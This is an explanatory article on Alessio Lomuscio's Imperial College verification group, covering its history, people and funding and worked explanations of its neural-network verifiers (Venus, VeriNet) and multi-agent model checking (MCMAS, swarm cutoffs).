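# Alessio Lomuscio's Verification of Autonomous Systems group: its members, methods and influence

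## The group and what it tries to prove

Alessio Lomuscio, Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London, leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL) in the university's Department of Computing. From 2012 or earlier until about 2023, the group called itself the Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS) group. It works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property in every case the proof covers, whereas testing checks only a sample. SAIL now lists applications ranging from perception and decision-making in autonomous systems to conversational assistants and agents that run business workflows. The group also looks for weaknesses in such systems, trains them to be more robust and works on monitoring them after deployment.

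Lomuscio took a degree in electronic engineering at the Politecnico di Milano in 1995 and a doctorate at the University of Birmingham in 1999, then taught at King's College London and University College London before joining Imperial in 2006, according to AcademicJobs, a careers website. His thesis was in epistemic logic, the formal study of what someone knows. In *Team*, Lomuscio says that Mark Ryan supervised his doctorate and that Nicholas Jennings, Marek Sergot and Michael Wooldridge, all researchers on logic or software agents, supervised his postdoctoral work. He has held a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies since 2018. He also founded a company, Safe Intelligence, to sell verification to industry.

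### Testing and proof

Silverman explains in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* that a tester can check how an AI autopilot lands an aircraft in the light of one specific sunset, while verification aims to cover all the lighting changes a sunset could create. There are infinitely many of these, so sampling cannot cover them all.

A toy network small enough to check by hand brings out the difference. Suppose the input is a single number x, the brightness of the scene, running from 0 (dark) to 1 (glare). The network turns it into a score, and a positive score means "there is a runway here":

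score = 1 − 30·max(0, x − 0.50) + 60·max(0, x − 0.55) − 30·max(0, x − 0.60)

This is a ReLU network, meaning a neural network whose units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. It has three units, one for each "max". A careful tester might try the eleven brightness levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the network would pass with a score of exactly 1 every time. But at x = 0.55 the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network fails to detect the runway.

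A verifier analyses the formula itself. Each unit is off (output zero) below its threshold and on above it, so between thresholds the score is a straight line, which takes its lowest value at one of its ends. Computing the score at 0, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 1 is therefore enough to check every brightness in between, and here it reveals the failure at 0.55. If the weights had been 10, 20 and 10 instead of 30, 60 and 30, the lowest of the five scores would have been 0.5, and the same calculation would have proved that the network never misses the runway.

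A standard property to check for classifiers is local robustness, which means that no permitted small change to a given input changes the network's classification. For images, the permitted changes are often all those that shift each pixel by at most some amount ε. The network is then locally robust at image x if every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all pixels i gets the same class as x. The toy network (with its original weights) is locally robust at brightness 0.50 if brightness may change by up to 0.02, because the score stays at 0.4 or above. The property fails if brightness may change by up to 0.04, because the score at 0.54 is −0.2.

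A local proof about one photograph of a runway does not settle what happens around the next one, and somebody still has to choose the photographs and the permitted changes. In an abstract published by I-X, Imperial's AI initiative, Lomuscio describes the guarantee as holding in a dense neighbourhood of selected inputs. The changes within such a neighbourhood can be pixel noise, changes of lighting, or "semantic" changes such as a new background or a turn of the object in three dimensions. Rules on pixels cannot define semantic changes, so the engineer defines them in a latent space, a compact set of coordinates for images that a separate generative model has learned. Ben Batten, who joined after a physics degree at Bath, described the wider ambition in SAIL's *Meet the new team member* (2020). He said existing tools covered only limited regions, and he wanted to scale them up towards the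 global robustness of a whole perception system.

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe, and complete if it can in principle settle every case. The safe version of the toy network (weights 10, 20 and 10) shows how easily a verifier can be sound without being complete. A quick method might bound each unit separately. Over all brightness levels, the first unit outputs something between 0 and 0.5, the second between 0 and 0.45, and the third between 0 and 0.4. Combining the worst values gives a lowest score of 1 − 5 + 0 − 4 = −8. That combination can never occur, since all three units depend on the same x and rise together, but the method doesn't account for this. It is sound, but incomplete because it has to return "don't know" for a safe network.

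The five-point check is both, but it takes far more computation on larger networks. Three units allow at most 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off, and a thousand units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Most of those combinations never arise, but a complete verifier still has to rule them out. The group's two main tools for neural networks, Venus and VeriNet, are attempts to do that with a manageable amount of computation.

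### From logics of knowledge to neural networks

The group first studied systems whose rules a person wrote. Lomuscio's website divides the research into periods, and the first two concern multi-agent systems of this kind, in which several programs or robots interact, each acting on its own information.

Epistemic logic treats an agent as knowing a fact in a given state if the fact is true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from that one. Suppose a robot is at the mouth of a narrow corridor and its sensor reaches only halfway down. If its readings would be the same with another robot at the far end, it does not know that the corridor is empty, even if the corridor is empty. With this definition, an engineer can state requirements about what an agent knows as well as what happens, for instance that a robot never enters the corridor without knowing that it is clear.

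To check such requirements, Lomuscio's work turned during the 2000s to model checking, which automatically decides whether a model of a system satisfies a formula of logic. The model lists the states the system can be in and the moves between them, and a program works through the states to check the formula. The group's model checker, MCMAS, accepts formulas about what happens over time, what agents know and what they can bring about by acting together.

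The number of possible states also makes exhaustive checking difficult here. Ten robots with ten possible positions each have ten billion joint states. A result for ten robots also leaves the case of eleven open, which is a problem for swarms because the number of active robots may not be known in advance. Lomuscio dates the work on scale to 2010–2017 and includes in it swarms, abstraction (replacing a model with a smaller one that preserves the property of interest) and "parameterised" systems, in which the number of agents is left open.

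Lomuscio dates the move to machine learning from 2015, so the two lines of work overlapped for a while. A learned component has only weights, with no written rules from which to build the older sort of model, so the proof has to deal with the weights directly. When Lomuscio (2018) advertised for someone to work on systems that learn, in *Postdoc position in Verification of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems*, he still introduced the group by its work on intelligent agents and MCMAS.

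From 2020 to 2024 the group concentrated on larger networks and richer kinds of perception. The current period, which Lomuscio dates from 2025, covers vision-language models, which handle images and text together; vision-language-action models, which also produce a robot's movements; and AI agents more generally. So far this seems to be a research direction with few tools of its own. SAIL's front page features two neural network verifiers, Venus and VeriNet, and a model checker for agents, MCMAS, all from the earlier periods.

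### When VAS became SAIL

The group probably changed its name from Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS) to SAIL in 2023 or early 2024. Its website is a poor guide to the date because old posts now carry the new name. According to SAIL's *Panagiotis Kouvaros re-joins the group as a postdoctoral researcher* (2018), Kouvaros returned to "SAIL (formerly VAS)" in July of that year. But in the same month Lomuscio (2018), in *2 Research Associate positions in Verification of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems*, was recruiting on a public mailing list for "Verification of Autonomous Systems" and signing with the web address vas.doc.ic.ac.uk. The mailing list is better evidence because nobody could edit it afterwards.

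In the same archive, Imperial College London's *2 Postdoctoral Positions in Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2012) shows the older name in use by December 2012. SAIS, a joint project with King's College London on the security of AI assistants, advertised a "VAS group" post that was to end in November 2023, and Kouvaros still wrote "Verification of Autonomous Systems" in 2023. The new name was in use by 17 May 2024, when Imperial College London (2024) advertised a job in the "Safe AI Lab (SAIL)". That notice was a re-advertisement, so the name may be some months older.

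The group's work stayed the same when its name changed. The SAIS advert and the May 2024 advert both describe a team "working on various aspects of safe Artificial Intelligence".

### Money, students and members

SAIL's *Projects* lists four grants. The Royal Academy of Engineering and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, funded work on verifying swarms from 2012 to 2020. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the group from 2018 to 2022 through its Assured Autonomy programme. EPSRC also funded the project on AI assistants (2020–2024), and the European Union funded EVENFLOW (2022–2025), a project on forecasting complex events with systems that combine learning and symbolic reasoning.

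The DARPA money did most to expand the group's neural-network work. It paid for Kouvaros's return in July 2018. Elena Botoeva came from the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano that October, according to SAIL's *Elena Botoeva joins the group as a postdoctoral researcher* (2018). Francesco Leofante joined a year later, after a doctorate at Aachen and Genoa, according to SAIL's *Francesco Leofante joins the group* (2019). Yang Zheng, whose Oxford doctorate was on the control and optimisation of large systems, came from Harvard in September 2020 to work on Venus, as he said in SAIL's *Meet the new team member* (2020). The three newcomers brought methods from elsewhere, which may help explain how quickly a group known for logic began to produce optimisation software.

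Doctoral students joined the group by two routes. Michael Akintunde and Edoardo Pirovano started with EPSRC funding in 2017, in the same intake as Yi-Ling Liu, according to SAIL's *Three new PhD students join the group!* (2017). From 2019 the group also recruited through the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, a publicly funded centre run jointly by King's and Imperial. Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *People* lists Lomuscio as its founding Deputy Director. The first three students to join this way were Alexander Manta, Henrik Aslund and Patrick Henriksen, who was already a Master's student in the group. The centre adds training that a single supervisor would struggle to provide. In Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Ben Batten*, Batten mentions work with stakeholders, outside academics and public engagement centres.

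Later recruits have come from more distant fields. Edward Stevinson worked in industry for six years, mostly on language processing, before starting in October 2022. Atri Sharma trained as an aeronautical engineer and had worked on clinical data at a start-up. In SAIL's *Meet the team member* (2023), he traced his interest to hospitals' reluctance to adopt models whose errors nobody could predict or measure.

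Applicants for a PhD in the group need a first-class or distinction-level Master's degree, or the equivalent, in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or physics, according to SAIL's *PhD Opportunities*. Those selected for assessment answer technical questions on papers the group sends them, present two or three papers related to their research interests and have an interview. New students meet their supervisor every week for half an hour to an hour. Once they have a topic, shorter weekly meetings alternate with longer technical ones. The whole group also meets twice a week to discuss its own work and new papers.

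The group is small. Lomuscio's team page in early 2026 listed four research staff: Abdelrahman Hekal, Milan Rakic, Sherwin Varghese and Yanghao Zhang. Hekal works on detecting inputs unlike those a model has trained on and on verifying systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning, as he explains in SAIL's *Abdelrahman Hekal*. Varghese, who is also a doctoral student, is trying to scale verification up to video, according to the profile *Sherwin Varghese*. The other doctoral students include Harleen Hanspal. The group took one to three students in each year for which it announced an intake, so the total is probably nearer ten people than thirty. It looks unlikely to grow soon, because all four of the listed grants have ended and it planned to take only one new PhD student in October 2026, if it could find the funding.

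## Proving properties of neural networks

### Turning a network into inequalities

The group's neural-network tools go back to Maganti's six-month master's project, *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, which Lomuscio supervised. Maganti looked for a way to prove which outputs a network can and cannot produce. As far as he knew at the time, others had analysed only toy networks in this way. He tried his method on networks that balance a pendulum, drive an underpowered car up a hill, sort news stories or read handwritten digits. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) then published the central idea in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, which is to rewrite the network as linear constraints and give them to an ordinary commercial solver.

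The technique behind this is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which means solving linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a single unit, y = max(0, x), whose input x lies between −1 and 2. The following constraints describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 2d, y ≤ x + (1 − d), with d equal to 0 or 1

The extra variable d is a switch. If d = 0, the third constraint forces y down to 0, and the second then allows only inputs of 0 or less, so the unit is off. If d = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x, so the unit is on. The 2 and the 1 come from the range of x. (The 2017 paper used one large constant in their place, and its switch ran the other way round.)

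To verify a network, the engineer writes such constraints for every unit and adds one that is met only when the property fails. For the runway detector, the added constraint is that the score is zero or less. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values include an input on which the network violates the property. If no such values exist, the property holds for every permitted input.

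The switches make this slow. Solvers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those that computed bounds already settle. The solver first lets each d take any value between 0 and 1, because linear constraints without whole-number variables are quick to solve. But this loosens the description. With x = 0 and d = 1/3, the constraints allow any y up to 2/3, although the real unit outputs 0. If the loosened problem has no solution, neither does the exact one, and the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately, and repeats. In the worst case, n switches lead to 2ⁿ cases.

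A unit whose input can never change sign is always on or always off, so it needs no switch. All other units are called unstable. There are therefore two ways to speed up the proof. One is to compute tighter ranges for the units' inputs, which leaves fewer units unstable and allows a closer approximation of those that remain. The other is to search the cases more efficiently.

### Venus

Suppose one unit receives x and another receives x − 1. Whenever the second is on, x is greater than 1, so the first is on too. The constraint d₂ ≤ d₁ expresses this and rules out one of the four combinations, in which the first unit is off and the second is on. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues built their tool Venus around such dependencies (*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, 2020). In a network with n unstable units, each dependency by itself excludes a quarter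 of the 2ⁿ combinations. The three units of the runway network switch on in order as the scene brightens, so their dependencies leave four of the eight combinations.

Dependencies also run from one layer to the next. Suppose a second-layer unit receives a − b, where a and b are the outputs of two earlier units, with a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. Its input ranges from −1 to 2, so it is unstable. Once the solver assumes that the unit producing b is off, the input is just a, which is never negative, so the second-layer unit is fixed too. More of these dependencies appear as the solver fixes more units, so Venus looks for them during the search. This takes time, though, and Venus ran fastest when it took only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 of the solver's opportunities to do so.

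Venus can also halve the range of an input and treat the halves as separate problems. This works well with five inputs and badly with the 784 pixels of a small image, so the program estimates when to stop halving and switch to the MILP solver.

Botoeva and colleagues tested it on three sets of problems. Two involved checking local robustness on images, from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The third used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They compared the tool with two outside ones, Neurify and Marabou, and with the group's own NSVerify, which uses the MILP encoding without the extras.

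| Tool | Digits: solved of 100 | Photographs: solved of 100 | ACAS Xu: solved of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| NSVerify | 95 | 100 | 6 |
| Neurify | 65 | 76 | 167 |
| Marabou | 0 | 0 | 156 |

On images, Venus's advantage looks larger over the outside tools than over NSVerify, which took 4.5 times as long in total on digits and 8 times as long on photographs. On digits, adding dependencies to the plain encoding cut the average time from 38 seconds to 26 on the images that every version could solve, but it solved no additional images. Solving the last two required a tighter set of constraints developed by other researchers. For ACAS Xu, the experimenters switched off the dependency analysis, and the big improvement over NSVerify came from splitting the inputs.

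Venus let the solver choose which unit to branch on. The next version, Venus2, presented in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021), branches on the unit with the most dependants. Fixing that unit also fixes its dependants, so each of the two resulting problems needs fewer switches. If the dependencies require some unit to be both on and off, Venus2 discards the case.

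Venus2 solved all 336 problems in their test, in 97 seconds on average. The runner-up, nnenum, solved 293 and averaged 237 seconds, while the original Venus solved 275. Its advantage was largest on hard problems. On a digit network with six layers of 256 units, and pixel changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, Venus2 solved all 25 problems and no other tool solved more than eight. When the experimenters made Venus2 branch on random units, it solved 18, so the choice of unit matters. On the easier ACAS Xu problems, nnenum was about six times faster, because building the map of dependencies takes more time there than it saves.

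### VeriNet

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* was originally the title of a 2018–19 postgraduate project report. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) reused it for their conference paper on the resulting tool, VeriNet. Venus passes the whole network to a solver, whereas VeriNet first computes bounds on the output and then gives the solver a much smaller problem.

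The bounds come from symbolic interval propagation. The crude method in the previous section bounded each unit of the safe runway network by a number and arrived at a lowest possible score of −8. The symbolic method carries formulas in x through the network. It encloses each unit between two parallel lines: over all brightness levels, the first unit lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x, the second between 0.45x − 0.2475 and 0.45x, and the third between 0.4x − 0.24 and 0.4x. Taking the worst line for each unit gives

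score ≥ 1 − 10(0.5x) + 20(0.45x − 0.2475) − 10(0.4x) = −3.95

The x terms cancel because the formulas preserve the fact that all three units rise together. This is much better than −8, but it's still negative, so it proves nothing yet.

VeriNet then uses a linear solver to find an input for which the bounds would permit a wrong answer, and runs the network on it. Often the network gets it right, and the apparent failure came only from loose bounds. In that case VeriNet starts a gradient descent search from the same input, repeatedly changing it in the direction that most reduces the margin of the correct answer. In the unsafe runway network, a search that starts at brightness 0.52 moves towards 0.55 and finds the failure, but one that starts at 0.3 makes no progress because the score is flat there. The search can therefore find a failure quickly, but it cannot prove that none exists.

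If it finds nothing, VeriNet refines the bounds. It picks the unit whose approximation does most to loosen them and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. In a simplified version for the safe runway network, splitting the first unit also splits the brightness range at 0.5. In the darker half all three units are off and the score is 1. In the brighter half the first unit is exactly x − 0.5, and the lines around the other two, redrawn for the shorter range, fit more closely:

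score ≥ 1 − 10(x − 0.5) + 20(0.9x − 0.495) − 10(0.8x − 0.4) = 0.1

Both halves are now positive, so a single split was enough to prove that the network never misses the runway. Larger networks need far more splits, but the bounds are exact once VeriNet has split every unit, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. It also handles networks with smooth sigmoid and tanh units, but without a guarantee of completeness.

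On digit-recognition networks of up to 1,024 units, Henriksen and Lomuscio found that VeriNet detected every failure in under a second, while Neurify ran for an hour on some of them without reaching an answer. Only one of these cases needed splitting, so nearly all the gain came from the gradient search. VeriNet also completed most of the harder safety proofs about ten times faster than Neurify.

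The paper's main result was for a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 units, to its authors' knowledge the largest that any complete method had verified. For changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, VeriNet proved the network robust on 37 of 50 images, found failures on nine and left four undecided. For changes of up to 0.5, it did not prove robustness on any image. Pixel values appear to be on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in which case even 0.5 is half the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

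### Choosing splits, and other relaxations

Henriksen's doctoral work then focused on choosing better splits. Splitting a unit removes its approximation error, and VeriNet ranked units by that direct effect. Splitting also tightens the ranges of units in later layers, which reduces their errors. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) estimates this indirect effect by working backwards from the output. For each pair of units, it calculates the fraction of the later unit's error that splitting the earlier one would remove, and adds that fraction of the later unit's score to the earlier unit's score.

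On a two-layer digit-recognition network, DeepSplit solved 75 cases in 32 seconds and about 8,600 branches with the full ranking, compared with 430 seconds and 174,000 branches with the direct effect alone. It was 90 times faster than VeriNet across the fully connected networks tested, and 12 times faster on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. These speedups are somewhat overstated, or at least hard to interpret, because they compare the cases each tool solved fastest, which may be different cases. Timeouts are easier to interpret, and DeepSplit had 21% fewer than the next best tool on the fully connected networks and 34% fewer on the convolutional ones. DeepSplit and Venus2 appeared at the same conference, and neither paper compares the two.

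The thesis also covers robust training, which trains a network from the start to resist small changes in its input, and repair, which adjusts a trained network to correct errors.

Ben Batten and Benedikt Brückner worked on semidefinite relaxation, a different way to loosen the problem. The output of a unit y = max(0, x) is the only y that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. Because the matrix can include products of variables from different units, it retains information about how the units vary together, which linear bounds on one unit at a time tend to lose. The full matrix is large, with about n² entries for n units. The method is incomplete by itself, but it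 can supply tighter bounds to a branch-and-bound search.

### Where the tools stand

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In the first round, VeriNet and Venus each placed in the top three in at least one category. VeriNet came second overall in 2021 and third in 2022.

The group has since dropped out of the rankings. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank seven tools, none from Imperial, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first, followed by NeuralSAT from George Mason University and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List. α,β-CROWN still appears to be the leading tool, since *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives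 it as the example of how complete verification grew to larger networks.

Like VeriNet, the winner passes linear bounds through the network and refines them with a branch-and-bound search. It runs the calculation on graphics processors, adjusts the bounding lines with gradient methods, and builds the consequences of each split directly into the bounds. For smaller networks it still uses a MILP encoding. Hardware can't fully explain the ranking, since PyRAT came third on a machine without a graphics processor.

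One absence doesn't prove that the group has given up on competing, as it may have had other priorities than preparing a tool for 25 sets of benchmarks. But maintenance seems to have slowed. Imperial College London's *Software* page describes Venus using its 2020 and 2021 papers and omits VeriNet, which the group's front page still features.

### Small networks and narrow properties

A network of 56,384 units is tiny compared with the models that people now use every day. The group has acknowledged this limit. In 2020 Botoeva and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would solve the scaling problem soon, and a year later Henriksen and Lomuscio wrote that the best methods did not scale to the networks common in computer vision. Most of the proofs above also concern only slight changes to one picture.

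The number of units is a poor measure of difficulty, however. Venus2 needed about ten minutes per problem for a digit network of 1,536 units, because changes of 5% leave many units unstable. VeriNet could handle a network nearly 40 times larger because the permitted changes were tiny. Larger changes don't always make a problem harder, though. When Botoeva and colleagues varied the size of the change on digits, Venus was slowest in the middle of the range, at 5–7%, because smaller changes left few units unstable and larger ones produced failures that were easy to find. A claim to have verified the largest network is therefore hard to judge without knowing the size of the permitted change.

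The objection about size is now much weaker for small controllers, some of which matter for safety. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and the properties to be proved specify which turns the system must or must not advise over whole ranges of positions and speeds. Complete tools now settle nearly all of these standard problems.

Another answer is to widen the range of properties that can be checked. DeepSplit accepts any combination of linear conditions on the outputs, where VeriNet had supported only local robustness. The group has worked with Boeing engineers on vision networks for aircraft, and its 2025 and 2026 papers cover vision transformers (a newer design for image networks), geometric changes to images and robust training. Other groups are doing the same. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing tool to video, networks that process graphs, small changes in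 a network's weights and questions of fairness. For problems too large to analyse exactly, it offers only probabilistic guarantees, which are useful but no longer cover every case. It isn't obvious that methods which struggle with a few thousand unstable units will carry over to the vision-language models Lomuscio's group now wants to study.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. While testing VeriNet, Henriksen and Lomuscio found a bug in Neurify that could have led to wrong results on convolutional networks. They also note that VeriNet's calculations treat arithmetic as exact, whereas real networks round at every step, so a property proved by a very narrow margin could in principle fail on the actual machine. They knew of no robustness result that had gone wrong in this way. PyRAT's developers account for rounding, and Maganti had already worked out an encoding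 that allowed for it in his student project. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one.

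## Verifying agents and robot swarms

A proof about a neural network analysed in isolation covers a single decision, but a robot makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Other robots may also change that situation.

### MCMAS

*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a mature version of the group's model checker, which dates from 2003. The user describes each agent in a small language called ISPL, listing the variables that make up its private state, the actions it can take, the actions its protocol allows in each state, and the rules for how its state changes once all the agents have acted. A special agent, the environment, represents everything else, such as a communication channel. The user then adds the starting states and the formulas to check.

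In their worked example, a sender tries to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that sometimes loses messages. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver does nothing until it gets the bit, then keeps sending acknowledgements.

MCMAS works out what an agent knows by treating two reachable states of the whole system as indistinguishable to the agent if its private state is the same in both. Suppose the bit is 0. Before an acknowledgement arrives, the sender's private state fits both a receiver that has the bit and one that has nothing, so the sender doesn't know which is the case. Once the acknowledgement arrives, only the first possibility remains, so the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver's private state is the same whether or not its acknowledgement got through, so the receiver never finds out that the sender knows. A stronger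 formula, which states that the bit is common knowledge, is therefore false. Common knowledge would require both to know the bit, both to know that both know it, and so on without end.

MCMAS can also check whether some agents can guarantee an outcome whatever the others do. In one test puzzle, a general races three horses against a king's three. Each of the king's horses is faster than the general's horse of the same class, but the general knows that the king will run his horses from fastest to slowest. MCMAS finds that the general can win and outputs his strategy, in which he loses the first race with his slowest horse, then runs his fastest against the king's second and his middle one against the king's slowest. By default, MCMAS lets an agent act differently in situations it cannot tell apart, which amounts to letting it guess correctly. An option forces the agent to act the same way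 in all of them.

MCMAS reports whether each formula is true or false, and it can often display a run of the system that shows why. When the group checked security protocols, such a run showed how an attack would work.

Because each extra agent multiplies the number of joint states, MCMAS stores sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes/no questions with the repeated parts merged. This works much better on some problems than others. In a puzzle where cryptographers find out whether one of them paid for dinner without learning who, MCMAS handled 60 cryptographers in 14 seconds, while a rival checker, MCK, did not finish 30 within a day. In the 100 prisoners puzzle, where prisoners can communicate only through a light switch, MCMAS took under half a second for five prisoners and at least 100 minutes for 25, the largest number for which Lomuscio and colleagues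 report a result.

Imperial College London lists later extensions that support richer logics, such as strategy logic, in which a formula can refer to individual strategies and combine them.

### Systems of any size

A checker, however fast, handles only one number of agents at a time. Kouvaros's doctoral thesis, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), addresses systems whose number of agents is unknown at design time. The engineer writes one template, of which every agent is a copy, and a property that applies to any of the copies. Kouvaros then looks for a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking systems up to that size determines whether the property holds for every size.

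*A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, illustrates this with trains. Each train runs on its own circular track, and all the tracks pass through one tunnel with room for a single train. Each train is first waiting, then in the tunnel, then away. It can enter only when a traffic light at the tunnel is green. The light turns red when a train enters and green when it leaves. The property to verify is that if a train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is.

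When the light is green, each of the n trains is either waiting or away, which gives 2ⁿ states. When it is red, one train is in the tunnel and each of the others is waiting or away, which adds n·2ⁿ⁻¹ states. Two trains have 8 joint states, 20 have about 11.5 million, and 60 have about 3.6 × 10¹⁹. The paper's figure of 10²⁷ for 20 trains is a misprint for 10⁷. An ordinary check took 22 minutes for 60 trains and did not finish within the one-hour limit for 80.

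The cutoff here is two trains. In a system of a hundred trains, whenever a train other than 1 or 2 goes through the tunnel, the light turns red and then green again before trains 1 and 2 can use it. Deleting all the other trains' moves therefore leaves a possible run of the two-train system. Anything two trains can do alone, they can also do while the other 98 wait. Since the trains are copies, whatever holds for trains 1 and 2 holds for every pair. The argument requires formulas that never mention "the next step", because deleting moves changes the number of steps. MCMAS-P, the extension of MCMAS that implements the method, checked the two-train system in under 0.1 seconds, and the result holds for any number of trains.

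This can't always work. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every template and every property. Some systems have no cutoff at all. Kouvaros and Lomuscio constructed one in which an agent can start a lap of a loop only after another agent has dropped out for good. The number of possible laps then depends on the number of agents, so a property that counts laps can hold for ten agents and fail for eleven. Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, regards such loops as impractical and points to evidence that real systems do tend to have cutoffs. He also sets out when the group can guarantee one, which depends on how the agents communicate:

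| Communication | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| All agents act at the same moment | A cutoff always exists, and a procedure computes it |
| Agents act in their own time and communicate by broadcast | A sound and complete method finds the cutoff |
| As above, but single agents can also interact with the environment | A cutoff exists if the environment never blocks an agent that is alone in the system |

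The trains belong in the last row. The light is always green when a lone train is ready to enter, so nothing blocks it. The original method also required each interaction to be possible in only one state of the environment, just as a train can enter only on green. With that restriction, the time to compute a cutoff grows in proportion to the size of the template. Kouvaros and Lomuscio later removed the restriction, but without it the time grows exponentially.

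Further extensions cover systems with several templates, for robots with different roles, and "open" systems, which agents can join and leave at runtime. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, covers the open case.

### Swarms and faulty robots

Robot swarms suit this approach because the robots are identical and follow simple local rules. According to Kouvaros, MCMAS-P made it possible for the first time to verify algorithms for aggregation (gathering and staying together) and foraging (searching for items and collecting them) for any number of robots. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) applies counter abstraction to the Alpha aggregation algorithm. This technique replaces the individual robots with a count of the robots in each state, so a single abstract model can represent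 swarms of every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also checked a related algorithm, Beta, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*.

Under Alpha, a robot counts the others within sensor range and is connected if there are enough. While connected, it drives forward. If it loses the connection, it turns round and drives back until it reconnects, then makes a random quarter turn and drives forward again.

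Swarms are supposed to tolerate faulty members, so in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio examined what proportion of faulty robots Alpha can tolerate. They added a second template for faulty robots, which at any moment may get stuck in one direction, take a wrong one, misjudge whether they are connected, or fail to switch between driving out and driving back. A set-up phase fixes the proportion of faulty robots. The requirement was that every healthy robot knows it will be connected infinitely often. This held with one faulty robot in four but failed with one in three, when the faults could split the swarm permanently.

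The paper concludes that Alpha tolerates any proportion below 33%. That goes slightly further than the checks, which don't settle ratios such as two in seven (29%). The model is also very small, a five-by-five grid with wraparound edges and a sensor range of one cell. The proof covers any number of robots on that grid, though with more than 25, some have to share a cell. The proof is good evidence about the logic of the rules, but weaker evidence about robots in a field. A later method, from 2018, finds the highest tolerable proportion automatically instead of testing one ratio at a time.

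Many swarm algorithms involve random choices, so an engineer may want to know how likely a swarm is to succeed instead of whether it always does. Edoardo Pirovano's work addresses this question. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) presents a method for checking what a swarm of any size does within a time limit, and tests it on an algorithm by which ants cover an area. Without a time limit the problem is undecidable, so the procedure in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2019), which Lomuscio and Pirovano tested on foraging, can end without an answer. Two tools from 2020 add strategies and faults. All four run on top of PRISM, an existing model checker for probabilistic systems.

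### Agents that contain neural networks

Michael Akintunde worked on agents controlled by neural networks rather than hand-written rules. At each step, the network takes the environment's state, a list of numbers, as input and outputs an action, which changes the state. If the environment's rule for updating the state is piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is, one step becomes a set of MILP constraints. For k steps, the tool chains k copies of these constraints, using the end state of each copy as the start state of the next.

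The first version, from 2018, allowed each action exactly one possible result. A 2019 extension, RNSVerify, handles recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Over a fixed number of steps, a recurrent network is equivalent to a longer ordinary network made of one copy for each step. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) then allowed each action several possible results, since nobody can predict, for example, exactly how hard a pilot will pull up. A property can therefore concern all possible futures or just one.

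They proved that even a simple question about such systems, whether they always eventually reach a given condition, is undecidable. The proof uses the loop to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two real numbers store what is on the machine's tape to the left and right of its reading head. The digits 1, 2, 0, for instance, could be stored as 0.120, and moving the head then means multiplying or dividing by ten and adding or removing a digit. Functions made of straight-line pieces can do this arithmetic. The system reaches the condition "accept" exactly when the machine halts, and no program can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts. The result holds even when each action has only one possible outcome.

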